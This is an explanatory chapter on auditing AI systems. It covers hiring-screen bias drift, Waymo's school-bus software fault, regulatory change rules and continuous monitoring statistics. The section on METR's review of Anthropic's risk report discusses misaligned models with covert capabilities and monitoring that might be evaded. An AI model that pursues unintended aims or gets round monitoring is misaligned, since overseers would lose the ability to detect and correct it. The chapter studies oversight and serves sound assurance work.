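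The auditor also tries to install an unapproved version, much as one would close a plant's shutdown valve to see whether it moves. If the servers accept the version, the control depends only on people remembering and obeying the rule. One rejected version doesn't show how often reviewers would catch a subtler fault, so the auditor could also have them review old versions that the company later had to withdraw, without telling them the outcome.

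### Internal audit functions

A company can do much of this work itself through an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues propose one for companies that build the most capable AI models. The internal audit profession dates from the 1930s, and these functions are now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

A safety team tests models, builds safeguards and advises on releases, while internal auditors check whether that work does what management believes it does. Auditors should not audit controls they recently helped design, so an engineer who moves from the safety team to internal audit needs a cooling-off period before auditing them.

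The reporting line protects this separation. The chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, the board approves it, and both the board and management receive the findings. If the auditors reported only to the executive in charge of launches, that executive could hide an awkward finding or cancel the next audit. Reporting to the board makes this harder, but directors can also want a profitable launch, so an outside auditor should check whether the board has ever acted on a serious finding.

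Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model audits examine dangerous abilities and the filters meant to block them. Audits of the surrounding systems cover areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance audits examine who makes decisions and on what information. Any one of these audits can mislead on its own. An audit of monitoring may show that the company would detect a user who got past a filter, but not how often users get past it. A governance audit is cheaper and stays valid for longer, but it might have approved Equifax's paperwork before its data breach.

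Internal auditors' main advantage over outside auditors is continuity. They know the systems, can follow a repair for months, and can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company. They can also examine how staff use a powerful model before its release, which outside evaluations mostly miss. Their main weakness, as with any internal audit, is credibility. People who understand both auditing and advanced AI are also scarce, and every audit takes time from the engineers and safety staff it examines.

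Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The case for internal audit at AI companies still relies on experience in other industries. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any internal or external assurance covered AI companies' governance as a whole, so nobody yet knows how well internal audit would work at these companies.

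### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document that adopts much of this structure. The National Law Review describes the four layers of control in the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence":

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to other systems.
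2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing known problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, monitoring and detection.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company corrects the problems.

The second layer is close to an internal audit function, and the fourth gives it a way to report to the board. But the accord is voluntary. It carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises it, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Companies don't have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results.

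The White House announced deadlines on 3 December 2026, after meeting the six companies again. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House statement. The companies are to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. In the meantime, they would have to use the companies' own policies as criteria or propose others.

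### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic shows what an outside reviewer can add, and how much depends on the terms. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.)

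Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with a chain of claims, much like a safety case. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would probably struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. The report also gives reasons to believe that undiscovered severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

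Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

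The shared verdict of "low" risk leaves out the reason for agreeing, which matters as much as the agreement. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan unnoticed, the risk is low even if the developer has misjudged the model's aims. But that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, whereas good evidence about safeguards might have carried over to the next model.

The reviewers also read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, because they might help someone evade the monitoring.

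Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal report, whereas even the lowest AI Assurance Level normally includes queries to the models. They therefore assessed Anthropic's argument but, unlike the hiring company's auditor, did not check its controls. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The veto power is still a weakness, because readers would probably never have heard of a review that Anthropic blocked.

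METR had more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI might speed up AI research dangerously. Anthropic shared the private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February version of the same section did not adequately support its conclusion. In all three reviews, METR's criticism of the evidence was more informative than its verdict on the risk.

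### What Cruise told regulators

The driverless taxi company Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, shows how an organisation can make a product's failure worse. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise met regulators the next day. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said Cruise had shown it video that ended at the taxi's first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video.

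Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras. An audit of the vehicle might have found these faults by testing what the taxi does after a collision.

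Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. They concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video in its meetings with regulators, who probably could not see it clearly because of a poor internet connection. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. They did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

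Cruise had chosen and paid both firms. A later federal case went further than the lawyers had. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report, a written account of the crash, had left out the dragging.

A drill might have revealed how Cruise would report a crash, which a road test could not. An auditor could give the staff on duty video and vehicle logs from an invented collision and ask them to prepare a report for the regulator within a day. The auditor would then check whether the report included the worst fact, who had approved the text, and whether anyone who noticed an omission could get it corrected.

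## When a change makes an audit out of date

An audit conclusion describes the system that the auditors examined. A change is material if it is large enough that people should no longer rely on that conclusion without new evidence. A conclusion about a company's habits in dealing with regulators may hold for years, while one about the software in its products may go out of date sooner because engineers replace that software every few weeks.

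### Where changes come from

The most obvious source of change is a new version, but a system's results can also change when its version number doesn't:

| Source of change | Hiring screen | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Engineers raise the cut-off score | An update changes how the taxi predicts other drivers' movements |
| Supplier's change | The supplier of the underlying language model alters or replaces it | A sensor maker changes the software inside a laser scanner |
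| New data or users | Layoffs elsewhere bring in more experienced applicants | Electric scooters become common |
| New place of use | An employer uses a screen built for office jobs to fill warehouse jobs | The taxis start work in a city with snow |
| Changed human practice | Recruiters stop reading past the top 20 candidates | Remote workers get less time to answer each question |

A change in who applies can greatly change the impact ratio. In an earlier example, a screen passed 39% of men and 36% of women for office jobs, and 9% of men and 11% of women for warehouse jobs. The overall ratio was 70%, because most of the women had applied for warehouse work. If men and women each split evenly between the two kinds of job the next year, the same program would pass 24% of the men and 23.5% of the women, a ratio of 98%. An auditor who looked only at the overall ratio might wrongly conclude that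 the engineers had corrected the program.

Changes in human practice are easy to miss because software records don't show them. If a taxi company halves the time its remote workers have to answer, the evidence will be in staff instructions and shift schedules. Suppliers' changes can be even harder to find, because the organisation that uses the system may not know about them.

### The same model a year later

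In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one audit over 13 months to see whether its results would last. In 248,400 requests, language models from five suppliers read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founder's name signalled gender and origin. The founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

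The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. A year later, the suppliers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available, under a name that includes the date of a fixed version. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests again, and once more five weeks later.

The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A value of 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

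| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. A joint test of nine effects, including these five, gave p = 0.005, so a shift this large across the nine would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. The results barely moved over the next five weeks, which makes random variation between runs a less likely explanation.

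The evidence for any single effect is weaker. Each founder's name appeared in 150 requests per round, and answers about the same name tend to resemble each other, so a strict test treats the 36 names, not the 5,400 requests, as the sample. On that test, none of the nine effects changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall from 0.47 to 0.37 is significant only if every request is treated as independent. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the model's pattern of bias had shifted, but could not say with confidence which part had changed.

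Facchini also could not determine why it shifted. OpenAI might have changed the model's settings or filters, or replaced the model itself. In 2025 Facchini did not record the model name returned with each answer, so the model used in that round has to be inferred from the program that sent the requests. Facchini developed the hypotheses about change after seeing the first two rounds of data, so this part of the study is exploratory.

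The evidence is firmer that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed while its name stayed the same. Its preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and the increase remained statistically significant after the strict correction. However, Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so nobody knows how much a model's results normally vary.

### When a supplier replaces the model

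Organisations often have to move to a newer model because the old one is no longer available. Facchini compared four models from 2025 with the successors their suppliers offered in 2026. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the old and new models, but in all four pairs the successor's overall pattern of effects differed from the original's.

The two DeepSeek models show why an auditor can't assume that a finding about one model holds for its successor. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would think the bias had shrunk.

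Cohen's d measures the gap relative to the spread of the amounts, so it can rise even when the gap in euros shrinks. With Mistral's successor, d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 although the gap fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, because the new model's amounts varied much less. A report that tracks a system over time should give both figures.

The two OpenAI models ran on the same day. For the other three suppliers, the old and new models' runs were a year apart, so the comparison mixes the effect of replacing the model with the effect of whatever else the supplier changed in that time.

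Facchini argues that a preference for elite universities is shared by a whole class of models and persists, but that evidence of it applies to only one model and goes out of date. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, and chose it partly because it was large and present in every model, so other biases may not persist in the same way. Gao and colleagues' tests of hiring decisions found that the advantage for white names in one 2023 model had disappeared or reversed in later models.

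The suppliers' documents give buyers little protection. Facchini examined documents from six suppliers and found notice periods of zero to six months for changing or retiring a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, the supplier had not kept to its notice period. New York City's law lets an employer rely on a bias audit of its hiring tool for up to a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

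Facchini wants suppliers to state the model version in every response. This would help an employer notice that a model had been replaced, but only if the supplier changes the label whenever it changes the model's behaviour. In the 2026 rounds, the label matched the requested name every time, including in the run where Claude's results shifted. An employer therefore also needs to regularly rerun a small set of test applications. An employer that ran an openly available model on its own computers would control when the model changes.

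### Change impact analysis

Repeating a whole audit after every change would be too expensive for a system that changes every few weeks. Change impact analysis is a method for deciding which parts to repeat. Suppose a taxi company updates the software that recognises cyclists. The new version is more accurate but takes a tenth of a second longer to process each camera image.

The auditor begins by listing what each conclusion depends on, including equipment, software, people and conditions on the road. A safety case makes this easier because it already links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The auditor then marks everything the update touches, whether directly or through something else:

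| Conclusion | Depends on | Affected by the update? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 11 metres ahead | Recognition time, speed, brakes, tyres | Yes, through recognition time | Recognition tests, but not braking tests |
| The taxi keeps to 20 mph beside parked vehicles | Map, speed control | No | Nothing beyond a few spot checks |
| The taxi stays stopped for a school bus | Recognition of the bus's lights, predictions about the bus, remote workers | Possibly | School-bus tests, with and without a remote worker |
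| Remote workers answer correctly | Training, workload, the picture on their screen | Only if the picture or the workload changes | A sample of answers |

In the earlier safety case, the taxi took half a second to start braking on a dry street and stopped after 10.2 metres. At 20 mph, another tenth of a second adds 0.9 metres, for a total of 11.1 metres. The taxi would now hit the pedestrian, although the update did not change the brakes and was meant to improve safety. The auditor can reuse the 60 braking tests but has to repeat the recognition-time tests. If the new tests confirm the delay, the company has to speed up the software or slow down the taxi.

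Finally, the auditor runs a regression set, a fixed collection of tests that the old version passed, including tests of behaviour that the update shouldn't affect. These tests can catch effects that the analysis missed, because its list of dependencies will probably be incomplete. The auditor can do this efficiently by running recorded scenes through both versions and having people review only those in which the taxi behaves differently. If that happens in 140 of 10,000 scenes, a small team can review all 140.

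Other road users in recorded scenes can't react to what the new software does, so the company also needs simulations or track tests in which they can. If the taxi passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 0.3% of scenes of that kind, but learns nothing about situations missing from the set.

The same method works for a hiring screen. Almost every conclusion about selection rates depends on the language model that reads résumés, so if the vendor replaces that model, the auditor has to repeat most of the tests. If the vendor changes only the page where recruiters see the results, the scores should stay the same, but recruiters may make different choices.

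### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's taxis have long had features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.

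The change altered the predictions that the features for giving way to buses relied on, but not the features themselves. An impact analysis that listed only the altered code would have left these features out, though it might have included them if it had traced where the predictions were used. A regression set with enough examples of stopped school buses might also have caught the fault before release.

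Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

Cameras on the Austin school district's buses film vehicles that pass illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the district reviewed its footage after a Waymo taxi passed a school bus in Atlanta. In a letter in NHTSA's investigation file, the district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem.

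Those five do not necessarily show that the correction had failed. Waymo only began installing it on 5 November, so some of the taxis may still have had the old software. An auditor would need to know which version each taxi was running at the time.

In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. It had already updated the software in all of them, so the recall brought no new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered the update sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

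The cameras continued to record violations, and the district's total rose from 20 on 1 December to 24 by the middle of January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said its performance had materially improved since the update. Four violations in those six weeks is a lower rate than before, but too few to show whether performance had improved. If about two of the weeks were holidays, the old rate would have produced six violations on average, and four or fewer about 28% of the time.

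The violation on 12 January followed a remote worker's wrong answer, which shows that the correction did not cover every cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Waymo could therefore be right that its taxis do better than human drivers around school buses and still not have solved the problem.

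In reply to NHTSA's query of November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging. To judge what that shows, an auditor would want to know how many stopped school buses the taxis had met in that time, which included the summer holidays, and whether the buses' cameras still worked.

An auditor should measure the behaviour that matters, use equipment the company does not control, and keep measuring in the same way after an update, as the school district did.

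### Whether the old miles still count

By July 2025 Waymo's driving system had covered 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, according to the document NHTSA issued when it opened its investigation that October. Waymo traced the school-bus fault to software it released in August. If that is right, data from the first 100 million miles could not have revealed the fault.

Starting from zero with every release would not work either. The August release was in wide use for about seven weeks before the correction, long enough to cover roughly 14 million miles. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be about 21 per 100 million miles, or 20 times the rate for American drivers.

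An auditor can still use the miles driven by an earlier version by assuming a limit on how much worse the new version could be. Suppose the earlier version drove 275 million miles without a death, which puts the upper limit at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the auditor is confident that the update raised the risk by no more than half, the limit for the new version is about 1.6. That assumption is difficult to justify. The evidence has to come from the impact analysis and the regression tests, which will be more convincing for an update to the passenger screen than for a new way of predicting traffic.

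Miles driven before a software change are also more relevant to some hazards than to others. After the August release, Waymo's earlier record was probably still good evidence about tyres and door locks, which didn't depend on the predictions, but it was poor evidence about any manoeuvre that did. An audit report could list the evidence for each hazard separately and state which software versions it came from.

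### When the law requires a new approval

Regulators, like auditors, have to decide which changes require a new review. If every change needed a new approval, companies would delay useful corrections, but if none did, an approved product could gradually become a different one.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it happens after the system goes on sale, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

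Using a hiring screen to decide whom to dismiss would change its purpose. Replacing its language model could affect compliance, but might not require a new assessment if the provider had planned for such replacements. The definition does not depend on who makes the change, so a supplier's unannounced change could also qualify, though the provider would have to notice it first. Providers of hiring systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a new one does not necessarily involve an independent auditor.

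The Act's duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could give some companies a reason not to improve an old product.

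The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed method for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets it instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

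Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 92% of strokes in 1,000 scans never used for training, and to do no worse than the old version on any existing scanner. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission to release a version that meets these requirements. The plan does not cover a version that fails them or one that also detects tumours.

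Such a plan makes an auditor's work much easier, because the criteria exist before the change and the company can't adjust them after seeing the results. But if engineers test many versions on the same 1,000 scans and release the best, its score will be partly luck. An auditor should check how often the engineers have used those scans and how many versions failed before one passed.

The UN's rules for driverless vehicles rely more on the manufacturer's own processes. According to a Mondaq summary, Regulation No. 185 will require manufacturers to maintain processes for software updates and to report unauthorised modifications. The regulation assumes that vehicles don't learn while driving, so retrained software has to be installed as an update, and the manufacturer and its auditors have a definite point at which to test it.

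An older UN rule, Regulation No. 156, covers vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. The software behind an approved function can also have an identification number, which the manufacturer changes when an update affects the approval, but buyers of language models have no equivalent.

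These rules may become less demanding. In October 2026 the Netherlands submitted a paper, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, that proposes regulating AI in vehicles through companies' management processes, including change control, so that model updates would not need re-approval. Waiting for approval could have delayed Waymo's November correction while its taxis were still passing school buses, but an outside review of the August release might have prevented the fault.

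Under all these rules, the company usually decides first whether a change is large enough to report. An auditor should therefore sample the changes the company classified as minor, as well as those it reported.

### Audits by date and audits by event

Brundage and colleagues propose combining three types of check. Auditors would examine the parts of a company that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and automated monitoring would cover things that can change at any time, such as a model's settings. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

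A fixed date has the advantage that nobody has to notice a change or admit to one. It also catches gradual shifts, such as recruiters coming to rely more on a program's scores, which never produce a single event. But if a system changes often, a yearly audit will be out of date for most of the year. Suppose material changes happen at random, three times a year on average. The share of the year during which the latest audit still describes the system is then

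(1 − e⁻³) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.32,

or less than four months. Auditing every three months would raise this to about 70%, at four times the number of audits.

Now suppose the auditor re-examines the system whenever the company reports a material change. If each re-audit is immediate and complete, the audit is up to date whenever the company reported the most recent change. A company that reports 80% of its changes would therefore have an up-to-date audit 80% of the time, with an average of 2.4 re-audits a year. A company that reports only 20% would have one 20% of the time, which is worse than with a yearly audit. Adding a yearly audit would raise the 80% to about 86% and the 20% to about 45%.

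Real re-audits take time, and changes tend to come in clusters, so these percentages are only illustrative. They do show that event-based audits depend heavily on honest and complete reporting. Facchini favours re-audits triggered by model changes, and a duty on suppliers to announce those changes. Without such a duty, an employer that buys its model from a supplier may not know there is a change to report. A sensible arrangement would combine event-based reviews with a fixed latest date for the next audit, and shorten the interval if the auditor finds unreported changes.

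The audit report can state when its conclusion expires. For the hiring screen, the conditions might read: "This conclusion applies to version 4 of the program when it uses the language model named below to screen applicants for office jobs. It lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the employer changes the cut-off score, the supplier changes or withdraws the model, or the employer uses the program for another kind of job." A taxi's audit could also lapse if a school district's cameras recorded more than a stated number of violations, so that expiry would not depend only on the company's own reports.

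## Checking the system between full audits

An expiry condition only works if someone notices that the cut-off score has changed or that the violations have passed the limit. Continuous auditing is one way to detect this, using software that records what the system does, calculates measures from the records and raises an alarm when a measure crosses a limit. A person then finds the cause and acts on it. Each step depends on the others, so even excellent logs are of little use if nobody has decided which values should trigger an alarm or who should respond.

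### Origins in financial auditing

Accounting researchers proposed continuous auditing in the late 1980s. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for internal auditors who had to examine large computer systems with no paper records.

*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains the method with the example of a billing system. The auditors' software copied reports that the billing programs already produced and extracted measures from them, such as the number of bills due, the number held back by serious data errors, and the total amount billed. It then tested whether the amount billed equalled the invoices received, minus those that failed the checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. A large enough gap raised an alarm. Auditors could therefore repeat every day a test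 that they would normally do once a year.

Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm, which also suit a hiring screen:

| Alarm | Example | Who examines it | What that person may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the auditing software | The log has had no entries since noon | The engineer who maintains the checks | Repair the fault and mark the gap in the log |
| Operational problem | Recruiters overrule the screen twice as often as last month | The recruiters' manager | Question the recruiters and call in the vendor |
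| Possible breach of the audit's criteria | The error rate seems to have doubled | The auditor | Demand full records and start an "exception audit" |
| Crisis | The screen rejects everyone with a foreign qualification | The auditor and senior managers | The managers can stop the screen, and the auditor can withdraw the audit's conclusion |

Companies should decide in advance how to respond when a check finds an anomaly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views from three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One participant complained that the plan was unclear once someone had detected an anomaly. For driverless taxis, whoever is on duty at night needs the authority to take vehicles off the road without waiting for a committee to approve it.

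Continuous financial auditing spread slowly. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of it. Audits of AI systems were further behind. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) found that they were still mostly manual, laborious and one-off.

### What to record

Waltersdorfer and colleagues suggest starting from the questions an auditor will ask and working back to the records needed to answer them. One of their cases was a government agency whose software extracts details from environmental permits. The agency wanted to track the program's average confidence in each type of detail over time. For this and similar questions, the software had to log its version, the time, whether each run finished, its confidence in each suggestion and any corrections by users.

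A hiring screen and a driverless taxi need similar logs, though the taxi also needs records of its sensors and controls:

| Record | Hiring screen | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Program, language model, instructions and cut-off score | Driving software, sensor software and map |
| Input | The application as the program received it | Camera, laser and radar data; location and weather |
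| Output | Score, decision and time | Objects recognised, movements predicted and path chosen |
| Control | None | Commands to the brakes and steering, and the vehicle's response |
| Human override | The recruiter's change and the reason for it | The question to the remote worker, the picture on the screen, the answer and the time taken |
| Later outcome | Interview, job offer, performance at work, successful complaint | Collision, traffic citation, footage from a school bus's camera |

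Separate records of commands and responses let an auditor tell whether a taxi stopped late because the software sent the brake command too late or because the brakes responded slowly.

A taxi's sensors produce too much data to keep it all. The company could keep the full data from the seconds around each collision or sudden stop, plus some randomly chosen minutes of ordinary driving. The random minutes matter because a taxi that fails to recognise a school bus doesn't brake hard, so nothing would trigger the recording.

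Few developers seem to keep logs that would satisfy an auditor. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, chosen because they showed some concern for fairness, privacy, transparency or security. Of 340 sampled lines of code that write to a log, 73.2% recorded no metric and were mostly debugging messages. Only 5.0% recorded the model's performance. One project calculated measures of fairness but saved them in a separate file instead of logging them.

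The researchers also surveyed practitioners. Of the 22 who replied, 21 agreed that logging fairness was vital for auditing, but none reported logging whether a model treats similar individuals alike. The response rate was only 0.8%, and public projects may differ from companies' private systems, so the study can't show what a typical hiring vendor records.

Foalem and colleagues propose logging measures such as the impact ratio, the model's accuracy and its training settings. These would show trends, but an auditor should also ask for the individual decisions. If a log contains only an impact ratio of 0.83 for March, nobody can later work out how many applicants the ratio covered or what it was for warehouse jobs.

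### Privacy and missing outcomes

A log this detailed can expose the people in it. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can identify someone even if the log uses a code instead of a name. An employer can reduce the risk by storing names and ethnicity data separately from the decisions, and by limiting the auditor's software to returning totals. Waltersdorfer and colleagues advise against collecting everything a system could record.

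A new Article 4a of the EU's AI Act lets the providers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The article does not require them to look for bias.

Deleting data early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If an employer deletes applications after six months, an auditor can't compare them with how well the new hires were performing after a year. One compromise is to keep complete files for a random sample of applicants until the next full audit and delete the rest sooner.

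Many outcomes never become known. Suppose an employer's screening system made 1,000 decisions. The employer knows how 600 of them turned out, and 12 of those were wrong. The error rate is 2% for the known cases, but it could be anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2% for all 1,000, depending on the other 400. To narrow the range, reviewers can read a random sample of the 400. The employer could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants who scored just below the cut-off, to gather evidence about people it would normally never meet.

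Some warning signs are visible immediately, such as a change in the average score or in who applies, but they do not show whether the decisions have become worse.

### A sequential test for the error rate

Suppose the last full audit found that 2% of a screening system's decisions were wrong. Reviewers now check a random sample of new decisions each week, and the auditor wants an alarm if the error rate rises to 4%.

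An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm. If the auditor applies it to each week's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if the system never changes. If the auditor instead tests all the accumulated cases every week, the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises with each test.

The running score from ballot-polling audits avoids this problem. The score, T, again starts at 1. Each wrong decision multiplies it by 4% ÷ 2%, which is 2, and each right decision multiplies it by 96% ÷ 98%, or about 0.98. The alarm goes off when T reaches 20. If the error rate is still 2% or lower, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the score.

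If the rate is now 4%, the logarithm of T rises with each reviewed case by an average of

0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.0079.

It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes an average of about 3.0 ÷ 0.0079, or 380, reviewed cases. The actual average is slightly higher, about 410, because the last error usually carries T past 20. At three minutes a case, 380 cases take about 19 hours.

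The auditor has to decide beforehand how large a rise matters. A test designed to detect a rise to 4% would take about 4,000 cases on average to detect a rise to 3%. Missed errors also slow detection. If reviewers recognise only 70% of errors, they will see the rate rise from 1.4% to 2.8%, and the same formula gives about 540 cases. If reviewers get better at spotting errors, the recorded rate can rise even though the system hasn't changed. Planting a few known errors each month would show whether reviewers had improved.

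Vadlamani and colleagues would extend this approach to auditing in general. They want auditors to continuously estimate the risk that a system is violating a stated limit, and to intervene when that risk becomes too high.

### When the date of the change is unknown

The figure of 380 cases assumes that the error rate was already 4% when the test began. More often, a system works well for months before something goes wrong, and T shrinks in the meantime. After 1,000 cases at an error rate of 2%, T would typically be about 0.002. If the rate then doubled, it would take about 800 cases for T to return to 1, and another 380 for it to reach 20.

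The solution is to reset T to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Factories have long used this method, known as a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment. With the reset, the alarm comes on average about 290 cases after the change. This is fewer than 380 because the reset also cancels some of the early falls in T.

However, the reset gives up the 5% guarantee. Because T can now restart any number of times, it will eventually reach 20 even if nothing has changed. At a steady 2%, this false alarm occurs about once every 3,300 cases, or roughly every eight months if reviewers check 100 cases a week. Raising the limit from 20 to 100 reduces false alarms to one in about 19,000 cases, or less than one every three years, but detecting a real change then takes about 490 cases instead of 290. The better limit depends on how much harm a delay of 200 more reviewed cases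 could do, which is a greater concern for a taxi than for a program that sorts invoices.

### Minimum samples and unannounced checks

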